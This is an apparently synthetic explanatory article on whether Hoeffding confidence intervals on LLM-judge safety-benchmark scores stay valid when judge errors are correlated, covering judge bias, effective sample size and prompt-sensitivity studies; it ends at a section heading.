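# Can LLM-judge scores support Hoeffding confidence intervals on safety benchmarks when judge errors are correlated?

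## What are judge scores, and what does Hoeffding's inequality promise about their mean?

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts that developers and researchers use to estimate how often a language model produces harmful output. Grading thousands of responses by hand is slow and expensive, so they often have a second language model, called the judge, score them instead. The published result is usually the mean of the judge's scores. That mean would have been somewhat different with other prompts of the same kind, or with a second round of answers to the same prompts. A confidence interval is the usual way to report the size of this variation.

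Hoeffding's inequality, a probability theorem from 1963, gives a confidence interval around the mean of a set of scores. The interval's width depends only on the chosen confidence level, the number of scores and the range they can lie in, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about how the scores spread out within that range. The scores must be independent, however, which is far from obvious when one judge grades every response and many prompts come from the same template.

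### How a benchmark produces its number

The evaluator starts with prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, covers several sets of prompts. The main set, the Production Benchmarks, contains conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. Another contains jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI had other models write the jailbreaks.

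The tested model answers every prompt, and each prompt and its response form one item. OpenAI runs these tests without system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers that help stop harmful answers in the finished product, so the result applies only to the model itself.

Next the judge receives the item and a rubric, a written account of what counts as harmful, and returns a score. In the simplest case, the score is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For GPT-5, OpenAI used "LLM-based grading models" to check whether each response was unsafe under its own policies. Other rubrics use a grade, say from 1 (harmless) to 5 (detailed help with a serious crime). HealthBench, a test of medical answers that appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), awards points for meeting listed criteria and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. A single score can also summarize several attempts. In one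 of the GPT-6 Astra jailbreak tests, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in every attack in a series, so the score is still 0 or 1.

The evaluator then averages the scores. If the judge marks 60 of 400 responses as harmful, the mean score is 0.15 and the benchmark reports a harm rate of 15%. Many developers instead publish the complement, such as OpenAI's safe completion rate or Anthropic's harmless response rate for its model Claude Opus 5. Either would be 85% here. The choice doesn't affect the statistics, since an interval around 85% is the mirror image of the one around 15%.

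The result depends on the grader as well as on the tested model, sometimes heavily. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes an attack that repeats the same harmful request word for word. Its success rate was 100% under a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when the language model Qwen3 graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across its system cards, because its graders, policies and datasets keep changing.

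So a harm rate means little without its judge configuration, which is the judge model together with its prompt, rubric and sampling settings. The term "harm rate" can also refer to two different quantities. The judged harm rate is the expected judge score over the items of interest under a stated judge configuration. The true harm rate is the expected score that a reference standard, usually careful human labelling, would give to the same items. If the manual review in the jailbreak example is accurate, the judged rate there was about 8 percentage points above the true one.

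### Confidence intervals and coverage

A 95% confidence interval is a pair of limits computed by a procedure that should capture the target quantity in at least 95% of repetitions of the study. The 95% describes the procedure, since any single interval either contains the target or misses it, and we can't tell which from the interval alone. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the target. It can fall well below 95% when an assumption behind the procedure is false. The half-width is the distance from the centre of the interval to either end.

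Repetitions only make sense if we say what would vary between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggested treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of questions. Each repetition then draws new questions, and the target is the mean score over the whole population. Under this view, a score varies both with the question drawn and with the randomness in the model's answer to it.

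Miller recommends an interval of the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For binary scores, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed mean and n is the number of questions. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes the mean more accurately as n grows. At any finite n, the interval's coverage may not be 95%. The lecture notes for UCSD's *MATH 281C*, a course in mathematical statistics, contrast this weakness with Hoeffding's inequality, whose guarantee holds at every sample size.

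This weakness matters in safety work because harmful responses can be very rare. OpenAI estimated that in ordinary use about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy, according to its automatic labels. A sample of 400 such turns would usually contain no violations, so p and the standard error would both be 0. The recipe would then return an interval of zero width, even though 400 turns without a violation don't prove that the model never violates the policy.

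*ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models against attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, reports safety rates on five sets of 500 to 1,400 dialogues, with gpt-5-mini as judge. It gives each rate a 95% Wilson interval, a type of interval for proportions that has positive width even when the observed proportion is zero. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the Wilson formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. For the average over all five sets, the paper instead resamples whole groups of dialogues about the same harmful behaviour, which allows for some dependence within a group.

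### The inequality and its proof

Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, proved a bound that needs no large-sample approximation. Take n independent scores X₁, …, Xₙ, each between 0 and 1. Let X̄ be their mean and μ the expected value of that mean. In its two-sided form the bound is, for every t > 0,

P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

The left side is the chance that the observed mean lands at a distance of t or more from its expected value. To turn this into an interval, choose an error probability δ (0.05 for 95% confidence), set the right side equal to δ, and solve for t:

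t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The interval X̄ ± t then contains μ with probability at least 1 − δ, for any score distribution and any sample size n.

The proof is short and uses independence at exactly one point. Sutherland (2025) builds it from elementary facts in *Concentration Inequalities*. Here μᵢ is the expected value of score i, and S is the sum of the deviations Xᵢ − μᵢ. The proof bounds the probability that S is at least nt.

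1. Take an exponential. For any λ > 0, S reaches nt exactly when exp(λS) reaches exp(λnt). The gain is that an exponential turns a sum into a product: exp(λS) is the product of the n factors exp(λ(Xᵢ − μᵢ)). The expected value of such an exponential is an exponential moment.

2. Limit each factor separately. Hoeffding's lemma states that for a single score between 0 and 1, the expected value of exp(λ(Xᵢ − μᵢ)) is at most exp(λ²/8). To see why, take the logarithm of that expected value as a function of λ. It starts at 0 with slope 0, and its second derivative is always the variance of a reweighted version of the score, which still lies between 0 and 1. No variable on an interval of length 1 has a variance above 1/4, and a second-order Taylor expansion then gives λ²/8.

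3. Multiply. The expected value of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their expected values, so the expected value of exp(λS) is at most exp(nλ²/8). **This is the step that uses independence.**

4. Apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its expected value divided by c. Here it gives P(S ≥ nt) ≤ exp(nλ²/8 − λnt). The choice λ = 4t makes the right side as small as possible, namely exp(−2nt²).

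Applying the same argument to −S bounds the probability that the mean comes out too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

These steps don't require the scores to share a distribution. Each score has its own μᵢ, and μ is the average of the μᵢ. A benchmark can therefore mix prompts that nearly always draw a harmful response with prompts that never do. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the inequality to M tasks with L runs each, where every task has its own probability of the outcome of interest. The half-width is the usual one with ML in place of n. Twenty tasks with twenty runs each count as 400 scores, provided the runs are all independent.

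The guarantee depends on the scores being independent. In an extreme case, one toss of a fair coin could settle all 400 verdicts. The mean score would then be 0 or 1 and the expected value 0.5, so an interval a few points wide would always miss the expected value, and coverage would be zero. Weaker dependence does less damage, but step 3 still fails as written. Zero correlation between every pair of scores is not enough for this step, because it has to split the expected value of a product of all n factors at once. Some versions of the inequality hold for dependent scores under other conditions.

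### What 400 scores give

For a benchmark with 400 items and a confidence level of 95%, the half-width is the square root of ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 400). The logarithm is about 3.69, and dividing it by 800 gives 0.0046. The square root is 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points, so the 15% harm rate from the earlier example has an interval from 8.2% to 21.8%.

| Independent scores | Half-width, scores from 0 to 1 | Half-width, scores from 1 to 5 |
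|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 percentage points | 0.54 scale points |
| 400 | 6.8 percentage points | 0.27 scale points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 percentage points | 0.05 scale points |

An evaluator needs four times as many scores to halve the half-width, because n sits under a square root. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% with 400 scores widens the half-width only from 6.8 to 9.7 points. The increase is this small because the proof uses an exponential of the deviation. The older Chebyshev's inequality, which Sutherland uses for comparison, uses the squared deviation instead. If the evaluator knows only that the scores lie between 0 and 1, it gives a half-width of 11.2 points at 95% and a useless 79 points at 99.9%.

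The last column of the table reflects the range of the scores. For scores between a and b, the half-width is multiplied by b − a, so a scale from 1 to 5 multiplies it by 4. In *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) applied this rule to human ratings of translations, some of them on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). On that scale, 400 independent ratings would give plus or minus 1.7 points. They also noted that the bound is pessimistic when scores vary little compared with their range, and tighter intervals exist for such cases.

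The range in Hoeffding's inequality must be the range of the scores being averaged, which is easy to get wrong when the raw scores have been corrected. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench results for length. On the Professional version, a long answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a short answer gains points. If an evaluator adjusted each response this way before averaging, a long answer with a raw score near 0 could fall below 0, and a range of 100 would be too small.

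When only one end of the interval matters, such as when a developer wants to show that the harm rate lies below some ceiling, a one-sided bound is enough, and ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ). With 400 scores between 0 and 1, this reduces the margin at 95% confidence from 6.8 to 6.1 percentage points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) derives the one-sided bound, as an alternative to a t-test, to put an upper limit on the quantity that its safety constraint restricts.

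In all of these versions, the half-width depends only on n, δ and the range, so an evaluator could calculate it before the judge scores any responses. This is convenient for planning a study, but it also means that the half-width doesn't account for dependence between scores. It is 6.8 points whether the 400 scores are independent or near-copies of one score.

### Three meanings of "correlated judge errors"

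People who worry about "correlated judge errors" may have any of three problems in mind.

The first is a bias common to all items. A lenient judge passes borderline responses throughout the benchmark, so its errors tend to be in the same direction. For the mean, judge bias is the judged harm rate minus the true harm rate.

Dependence can arise between items that are built alike. Benchmarks often include many prompts made from one template or by paraphrasing one prompt. The items in such a template family resemble each other, so the tested model tends to respond to them similarly and the judge tends to make similar errors on them.

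Finally, the scoring procedure can make scores dependent even when the items are unrelated. For example, if an evaluator puts several responses into one judge prompt, the verdict on the first may affect the verdict on the second.

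## What does the interval cover when one fixed judge scores every item?

If one fixed judge scores independently drawn items, the scores are also independent, and the Hoeffding interval keeps its full guarantee. This holds however biased the judge is. A judge that is too strict on every item makes errors in the same direction, but this doesn't violate Hoeffding's independence condition. However, the guarantee applies to the judged harm rate, which can be far from the true one.

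### Why a biased judge can still give independent scores

Suppose an evaluator draws 400 prompts independently from a large population, collects one response to each, and sends every item to the judge in a separate call. The prompt, the randomness in the tested model's response, and the randomness in the judge's scoring are then all drawn independently for each item. Any two scores share only the judge configuration, which is constant and so does not make them statistically dependent.

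Let Zᵢ stand for everything that varies in item i, and let f be the judge configuration, so that score i is f(Zᵢ). If Z₁, …, Zₙ are independent, then f(Z₁), …, f(Zₙ) are independent for any function f. For example, a judge that flagged every response containing the word "sodium" would measure harm poorly, but its scores would still be independent, so the multiplication step in Hoeffding's proof would be valid.

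Much of the statistical work on judges assumes that one fixed judge scores every item. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) treat the judge as a fixed function and apply it to independent test items. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) aim to certify that a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold, and they also let the verdict on a given response vary between calls. Hoeffding's inequality applies in both cases.

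Shared bias doesn't count as correlation because correlation depends on how each score deviates from its own expected value. If a judge's strictness adds 9 points to the expected score, subtracting the expected score removes them. Similarly, if a bathroom scale reads two kilograms heavy, its readings for two strangers are independent, though both are too high. Weighing a thousand more people won't remove the two-kilogram error from the average.

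Updating the judge model halfway through the run need not break independence either, since Hoeffding's inequality allows scores to have different expected values. However, the target becomes a blend of two judged harm rates. Repeated scores are more dangerous. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had each judge score the same material three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical because the gateway handling the calls was returning stored answers. Counting those repeats as new scores would have tripled n without adding any information.

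### A true rate of 5% and a judged rate of 14%

Take a model whose responses are harmful 5% of the time, and a judge that flags 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones. The judged harm rate is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14.

Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces about two thirds of the flags. The share of flagged responses estimates the probability that the judge flags a response, which is 14%. The true harmful rate is 5%, so the judge bias is 9 percentage points. Fiedler (2026) makes the same point in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* about judges that grade answers as correct or incorrect. The raw average estimates the probability of a favourable verdict, which equals the true accuracy for every model only if the judge is perfect.

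The binomial distribution gives the chance that a 95% Hoeffding interval contains each of the two rates:

| Items | Half-width | Contains the judged rate, 14% | Contains the true rate, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | over 99.9% | about 90% |
| 400 | 6.8 points | over 99.9% | about 11% |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | over 99.9% | almost never |

With 100 items, the interval is wide enough that it usually contains both the true rate of 5% and the judge's expected flag rate of 14%. With 400 items, it includes 5% only if the judge flags 47 responses or fewer, and the expected number is 56. With 2,000 items, the judge would have to flag at most 160 responses, against an expected 280, so the interval almost certainly excludes the true rate.

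The turning point comes when the half-width equals the judge bias. For a bias of size b, this happens at

n = ln(2/δ) / (2b²),

or about 228 items for a bias of 9 points at 95% confidence. A bias of 2 points doesn't reach this stage until about 4,600 items, and a bias of 1 point until about 18,400. A slightly biased judge on a small benchmark may therefore do little damage to coverage, though only because the interval is so wide.

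Once the judge's upward bias b exceeds the interval's half-width t, Hoeffding's inequality itself shows how fast coverage of the true rate falls. The interval can contain the true rate only if the observed mean is at least b − t below its expected value. The probability of this is at most exp(−2n(b − t)²), which for 2,000 items is below one in a million when b − t is at least 0.06.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) simulated judges of unequal reliability and compared two ranking models, one of which treated all judges as equally reliable. That model's 95% intervals covered the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank while the bias stayed the same.

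### Which way the error goes

Lee and colleagues' formula for the judge's average makes the direction of the error easy to work out. If the judge flags a share s of harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones, then

judged harm rate = f + (s − f) × true harm rate.

In the example, the judged rate is 10% plus 0.8 times the true rate, so a model that never produced a harmful response would still score 10%. If a developer halved the true harm rate from 5% to 2.5%, the judged rate would fall only from 14% to 12%.

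The two kinds of error cancel when the true harm rate equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is 50% for this judge. Below that rate the judge overstates harm, and above it the judge understates it. Safety benchmarks often have low harm rates, but some judges understate harm even at low rates. For example, a judge that flags half of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones understates harm once the true rate exceeds about 2%.

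A judge this lenient can let a model pass when it should fail. Suppose a developer must show that the harm rate is below 10%, but the true rate is 12% and the judged rate is 6.9%. With a one-sided Hoeffding bound at 95% confidence, the model wrongly passes about 1% of the time with 400 items, about three quarters of the time with 2,000, and nearly always with 10,000. Feng and colleagues avoid this by also translating the threshold into a judged rate. For this judge, a true rate of 10% corresponds to a judged rate of 5.9%, so the developer should compare the judge's average with 5.9%. The translation requires s and f, which Feng and colleagues estimate from human labels.

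In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge answers that people had already voted on in Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They used three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes each. When GPT-5.2 compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an uncorrected 90% interval around the judge's win rate covered the human win rate almost every time, because the judge's many mistakes roughly cancelled. The interval never covered the human win rate when GPT-4o-mini judged the same pair, or when either judge compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B.

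The contrast between nearly 100% and 0% is partly due to the design. Chen and colleagues measured coverage over 1,000 random splits of the same votes, and every test set contained 90% of them, so the judge's win rate hardly changed from one split to the next. Fresh votes would have given less extreme figures. Still, good coverage in one comparison was no evidence that the same judge would do well in another.

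### When the judge configuration is itself a random draw

The analysis so far treats the judge configuration as fixed, which is enough for an evaluator who reports "14% under this judge, with this rubric." But many readers take a harm rate as a fact about the tested model and would expect another competent judge to give much the same figure. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese-language benchmark for safety judges, lists several factors besides the responses that affect a judge score, including the judge's template, the line the reference standard draws between safe and unsafe, and the rule for disputed outputs. Another team could reasonably have chosen differently on each.

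For the interval to reflect uncertainty about the choice of judge, we have to treat the judge configuration as a random draw from those an evaluator might have used. The scores are then dependent, because a flag on the first item makes it more likely that the evaluator drew a strict judge, which raises the expected score on the second item.

The size of the effect follows from the law of total covariance. Let G be the configuration drawn and m(G) its judged harm rate. The covariance between two scores has two parts, the average covariance once we know G and the covariance between the two expected scores as G varies:

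Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ | G)] + Cov(m(G), m(G)) = 0 + Var(m(G)).

The zero is the independence result for a fixed judge. Write σ² for the variance of a single score and ρ for Var(m(G))/σ², which is the correlation between any two scores. In the language of clustered data, ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, and the whole benchmark is one cluster. The variance of the mean adds up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and divides the total by n²:

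Var(X̄) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

Adding items shrinks the second term, but the first term doesn't depend on n, so the variance of the mean can't fall below ρσ². This lower bound is the variance of the judged harm rate across configurations.

The effective sample size says the same thing as a count of scores. The mean of k independent scores has variance σ²/k, and setting this equal to the variance above gives

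k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The denominator is the design effect. As n grows, k rises towards 1/ρ and never passes it.

Even a small correlation between scores can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose half of the plausible configurations have a judged harm rate of 10% and the other half 18%. The average is 14%, the variance between configurations is 0.04² = 0.0016, and a single score has variance 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204. The ratio of these variances, ρ, is about 0.013, which limits the effective sample size to about 75 however many items the benchmark has. A benchmark of 400 items is equivalent to about 63 independent scores, and one of 10,000 items to just under 75.

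Hoeffding's formula would still use the number of items, whether 400 or 10,000. With 400 items, its interval would contain the 14% average in about 95% of repetitions, because the formula allows for much more variance than these scores have. With 2,000 items, the interval would contain the average in only about 10% of repetitions, because every judge in this example is 4 points from the average and the half-width is only 3 points.

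Real judges can differ by much more. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and then score all the answers from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers averaged 8.02 ± 0.15 when Qwen itself was the judge and 5.99 ± 0.23 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. Each of these 95% intervals may well be correct for its own judge, but they are more than 1.6 points apart.

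Zhu and colleagues' variance estimates imply a ρ between 0.18 and 0.29 on MT-Bench, depending on which model wrote the answers. If a single judge drawn at random from those five scores every item, the effective sample size can't exceed about 3.5 to 5.5, however many items it scores. These figures come from a quality test and a panel that mixes a small open model with much stronger ones, so they shouldn't be applied to harm scores from similar judges.

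Using a single judge also limits how reliable comparisons between models can be, however many items it scores. Equal strictness toward every model cancels out in a comparison, but a judge may favour some models over others. Anand calculated how much of the variation in scores would reflect lasting differences between the tested systems if one judge scored an unlimited number of items. On MT-Bench questions, the share was 60% when calculated from a panel of nine judges. It rose to about 80% without three judges included to test the method: a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a second copy of a model already on the panel.

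The main objection to the random-judge view is that nobody draws judges at random. Evaluators pick them for price or reputation, or out of habit, and there is no agreed population of judge configurations. The value of ρ depends on which population we assume, so the 1/ρ ceiling is only as well justified as that assumption. Whichever population we assume, the first term of the formula does not contain n.

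An evaluator with a single judge also can't estimate ρ from the scores. All the scores share the same draw of G, so the evaluator can't tell from their spread how another configuration would have scored the same items. The evaluator needs at least a second configuration to see how scores vary between configurations.

ρ also doesn't measure judge bias. Zhu and colleagues note that their method doesn't remove bias shared by the whole panel from the panel's average. If 5% of responses were harmful, and every plausible configuration flagged 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones, each would have a judged harm rate of 14%. Then ρ would be zero and the scores would be independent even over random draws of the judge, but the interval would be centered around 14%, 9 points above the true rate.

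### A population of prompts, or this benchmark only

The evaluator also has to decide whether to treat the prompts as random. Miller recommends treating them as a sample from a larger population. If the evaluator is instead interested in the benchmark itself, a repetition of the study uses the same prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on a broader population of similar questions "generalized accuracy" and performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy".

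For a fixed benchmark and a fixed judge, let pᵢ be the probability that the judge flags the model's response to prompt i. The interval's target is the average of the pᵢ. Only the sampling of the model's responses and the judge's verdicts is random. The usual Hoeffding half-width applies even when the pᵢ differ.

Shared templates create no dependence between scores in this case. Suppose two prompts are paraphrases of each other and each has a 90% chance of drawing a flagged response. Their scores will usually match, but only because both chances are high. Given the prompts, the tested model samples each response independently, so learning that the first was flagged leaves the second's chance at 90%. Shared templates can create dependence if the evaluator wants to generalize to a population of prompts, because the choice of template is then random too and every item in the template family shares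 it.

This decision changes the interval's width when tasks are run repeatedly. In the earlier case of twenty tasks with twenty runs each, the 400 scores give a half-width of 6.8 points for those twenty tasks. For a population of tasks, runs of the same task share one random draw, the task itself, so the evaluator should average the runs within each task and use n = 20. The half-width is then 30 points.

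Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured a similar gap with conventional intervals. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and scored the programs with the problem site's own tests, so judge bias could not affect the results. For a typical model, an interval computed by pooling all 495 runs was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems of the same kind, and about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems tested.

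The interval was too wide for the fixed set of problems because the models were so consistent. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Most of the variation in scores came from differences between problems, which aren't noise when the same problems are used again.

Ye (2026) shows in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that Hoeffding-type intervals remain valid for a fixed benchmark but are wider than necessary. In Ye's extreme case, a model always succeeds on half of the problems and never on the other half, so its average is exactly one half in every repetition. A Hoeffding interval for 400 such problems still has a half-width of 6.8 points.

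A fixed-benchmark interval suits a comparison of two models on the same published prompts. Safety claims usually also cover the other prompts that real users will send, so they need the population view. They also need prompts that represent that population, because Hoeffding's inequality does not correct for prompts drawn from the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues concede that their problems were the most recent ones on the site, not a random sample, and Fiedler attaches the same condition to results on a standard knowledge test. The condition is harder to meet in safety work, where people or models often write prompts specifically to be difficult.

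### When nothing is random

Some evaluators set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero so that results are repeatable. For a fixed benchmark, this removes most or all of the noise. Miller advises against doing this to reduce variance because it can change the quantity being measured. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across a set of true-or-false questions, for an average of two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1 and the average rises to three quarters. Similarly, a prompt that draws a harmful reply 40% of the time in normal use could appear perfectly safe at temperature zero.

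If the prompts are fixed and both the tested model and the judge are deterministic, every repetition returns the same number. The observed mean is then the judged harm rate for that benchmark, and any interval around it, even one of zero width, contains that rate every time. The 6.8-point Hoeffding margin for 400 items therefore doesn't measure any uncertainty in the result. If the judge flags 56 of the 400 responses, the judged harm rate is exactly 14%, but careful human labelling of the same responses could find only 20 harmful ones, or 5%.

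## How large are the errors a judge shares across items?

The 9-point judge bias in the running example is invented. Measured biases range from almost zero to more than 40 points, depending on the judge, its prompt and the responses it scores. For a benchmark of 400 items, the Hoeffding half-width is 6.8 points. When the bias exceeds that, the interval usually misses the true harm rate, though it still covers the judged rate.

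Errors add to a judge's bias only if they don't cancel out. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 language models judge which of two responses was safer, then repeated the comparisons, both times at temperature zero. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes on the second run, but the changes largely cancelled out, and the tested models' win rates moved by only 0.5 points. With the same judge, adding an apology to one model's responses moved its win rate by 15 points, because the apology tended to push votes in the same direction.

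### One judge with twelve prompts

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) measured how much the judge's prompt alone can change a harm rate. Each of six models responded once to every request in HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, then judged every response under each of 12 prompts.

All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. In six of them, the judge had to split the response into claims and check each one, and in the other six it had to give a single overall verdict. Within each group, half the prompts gave the judge an expert persona and half only described the task. Zhang wrote three wordings of each of these four designs.

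| Tested model | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate | Swing across all 12 prompts | Largest swing from rewording one design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 points | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 points | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 points | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 points | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
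| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

For DeepSeek V3, the Hoeffding interval around the lowest rate runs from 6.5% to 20.1%, and the one around the highest runs from 30.7% to 44.3%. The intervals are more than 10 points apart, although the judge read the same 400 responses both times. Zhang left out the 4.6% of verdicts that came back in an unreadable format, but allowing for them increases each half-width only to about 6.9 points, so the intervals still don't overlap. For GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two intervals don't overlap either, and for Kimi K2.5 they are on the border of overlapping.

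Most of this comes from the wording of the prompts. DeepSeek V3's harm rate was 13.3% with a claim-by-claim prompt that introduces the judge as "an expert in AI safety assessment", and 33.3% with another that introduces it as "a seasoned content safety specialist". The third wording of each design was the strictest in nearly every comparison, for no reason apparent from the prompts. The deliberate differences mattered much less. Asking for an overall verdict raised the average harm rate from 10.7% to 13.6%, and dropping the persona raised it from 11.4% to 12.9%.

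The gap between the highest and lowest of the 12 rates compares the two most extreme prompts, so it overstates the effect of a typical choice of prompt. Even so, DeepSeek V3's average rate over all 12 prompts was 26.2%, and only five prompts gave a rate within 6.8 points of that. An evaluator who picked a prompt at random would therefore have had less than an even chance of reporting an interval that contained the average.

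We can also put these rates into the formula for a randomly drawn judge configuration, treating the 12 prompts as the whole population. For DeepSeek V3's responses, the correlation ρ between scores is about 0.037, and 400 items carry as much information about the 12-prompt average as 26 independent scores. For GPT-4.1's responses, scored by the same judge with the same prompts, ρ is about 0.001 and the effective sample size is about 280.

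The results for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 are the main counter-evidence. Their harm rates varied by less than the half-width, so an interval around any of the 12 results would have contained the other 11. Both models had low harm rates throughout, which suggests that few of their responses were borderline enough for the judge's verdict to change with the prompt. The order of the prompts by strictness also varied between models. The judge found more harm with the claim-by-claim prompts than with the overall-verdict prompts for MiniMax M2, but less for DeepSeek V3.

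This affects comparisons between models. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times, and in 84% of the resamples at least two prompts disagreed about whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safer. DeepSeek V3 remained the least safe in almost every resample.

The type of request matters even more. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harm rate moved by 39.6 points across the prompts. Harassment requests had a harm rate of zero under every prompt. The other five categories, which include cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, moved by 1.6 to 5.4 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall harm rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, and copyright could account for up to 9.9 of those 11.9 points. This split is approximate because Zhang's category figures imply a somewhat lower average harm rate than the figures for each model. Without the copyright items, that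 average would have moved by at most 3.5 points, well within the 7.8-point half-width for the remaining 300 items. The headline result therefore depends largely on whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text counts as harmful, and it shouldn't be applied directly to a benchmark about weapons.

Zhang collected no human labels, so we don't know which prompt is most accurate. But the responses have only one true harm rate, so at least one of the two prompts that gave 13.3% and 37.5% must be off by 12.1 points or more, nearly twice the half-width.

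In a second run, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judge models. GLM-5 received only the third wordings, which were the strict ones, and returned the highest average harm rate of the three, 14.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 17% with those same prompts, so the prompts explain GLM-5's apparent strictness. An evaluator who changes the judge model and the prompt together can easily attribute the difference to the wrong one.

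### Equivalent rewrites and new definitions

Nobody checked whether the 12 prompts in Zhang's experiment asked for the same thing. The phrase "seasoned specialist", for example, may lead a judge to be stricter. To avoid this problem, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had three annotators compare each rewritten policy with the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and the level of risk that counts as a violation. The main analysis included a rewrite only if all three agreed that it preserved all six. The judges then read records of AI agents' actions and marked them safe or unsafe. To separate the effect of the wording from ordinary noise, Weng and colleagues also reran the original policy and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed without any rewording.

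The remaining effects were much smaller than Zhang's. Across four inexpensive judges, equivalent rewrites flipped between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond rerun noise. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front was often the most disruptive change, and it flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge in the study, flipped no more often under the rewrites than on a plain rerun.

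These are flip rates, so they can't be compared directly with shifts in a harm rate. If 9% of verdicts flip, the mean score moves by 9 percentage points only if every flip goes the same way, and it doesn't move at all if the flips split evenly. An excess flip rate of 7.6% could therefore reflect a serious shared error or have almost no effect on the mean.

When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the five judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of records marked unsafe fell by 59 percentage points. The researchers had deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so verdicts on an ordinary benchmark would probably change less. These changes are also not judge errors, since the judges were doing what the new policy asked.

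But it does suggest a reason for Zhang's swings. If a judge responds this strongly to the threshold for harm, small cues in the wording can set that threshold when the rubric leaves it vague. For an evaluator, stating the threshold precisely may matter more than choosing between a persona and a plain instruction.

A precise definition helps only if the judge applies it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges unusual safety definitions, such as one that counted sexual content as safe. The judges mostly kept to the boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training. This seems to conflict with the strict-to-lenient result, but relaxing a familiar standard is easier for a judge than reversing it.

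A learned boundary like this can produce errors shared across items. If a benchmark for a medical product permits frank discussion of drug doses but the judge was trained to flag it, the judge will tend to make the same mistake on every item about doses.

### Judge bias measured against human labels

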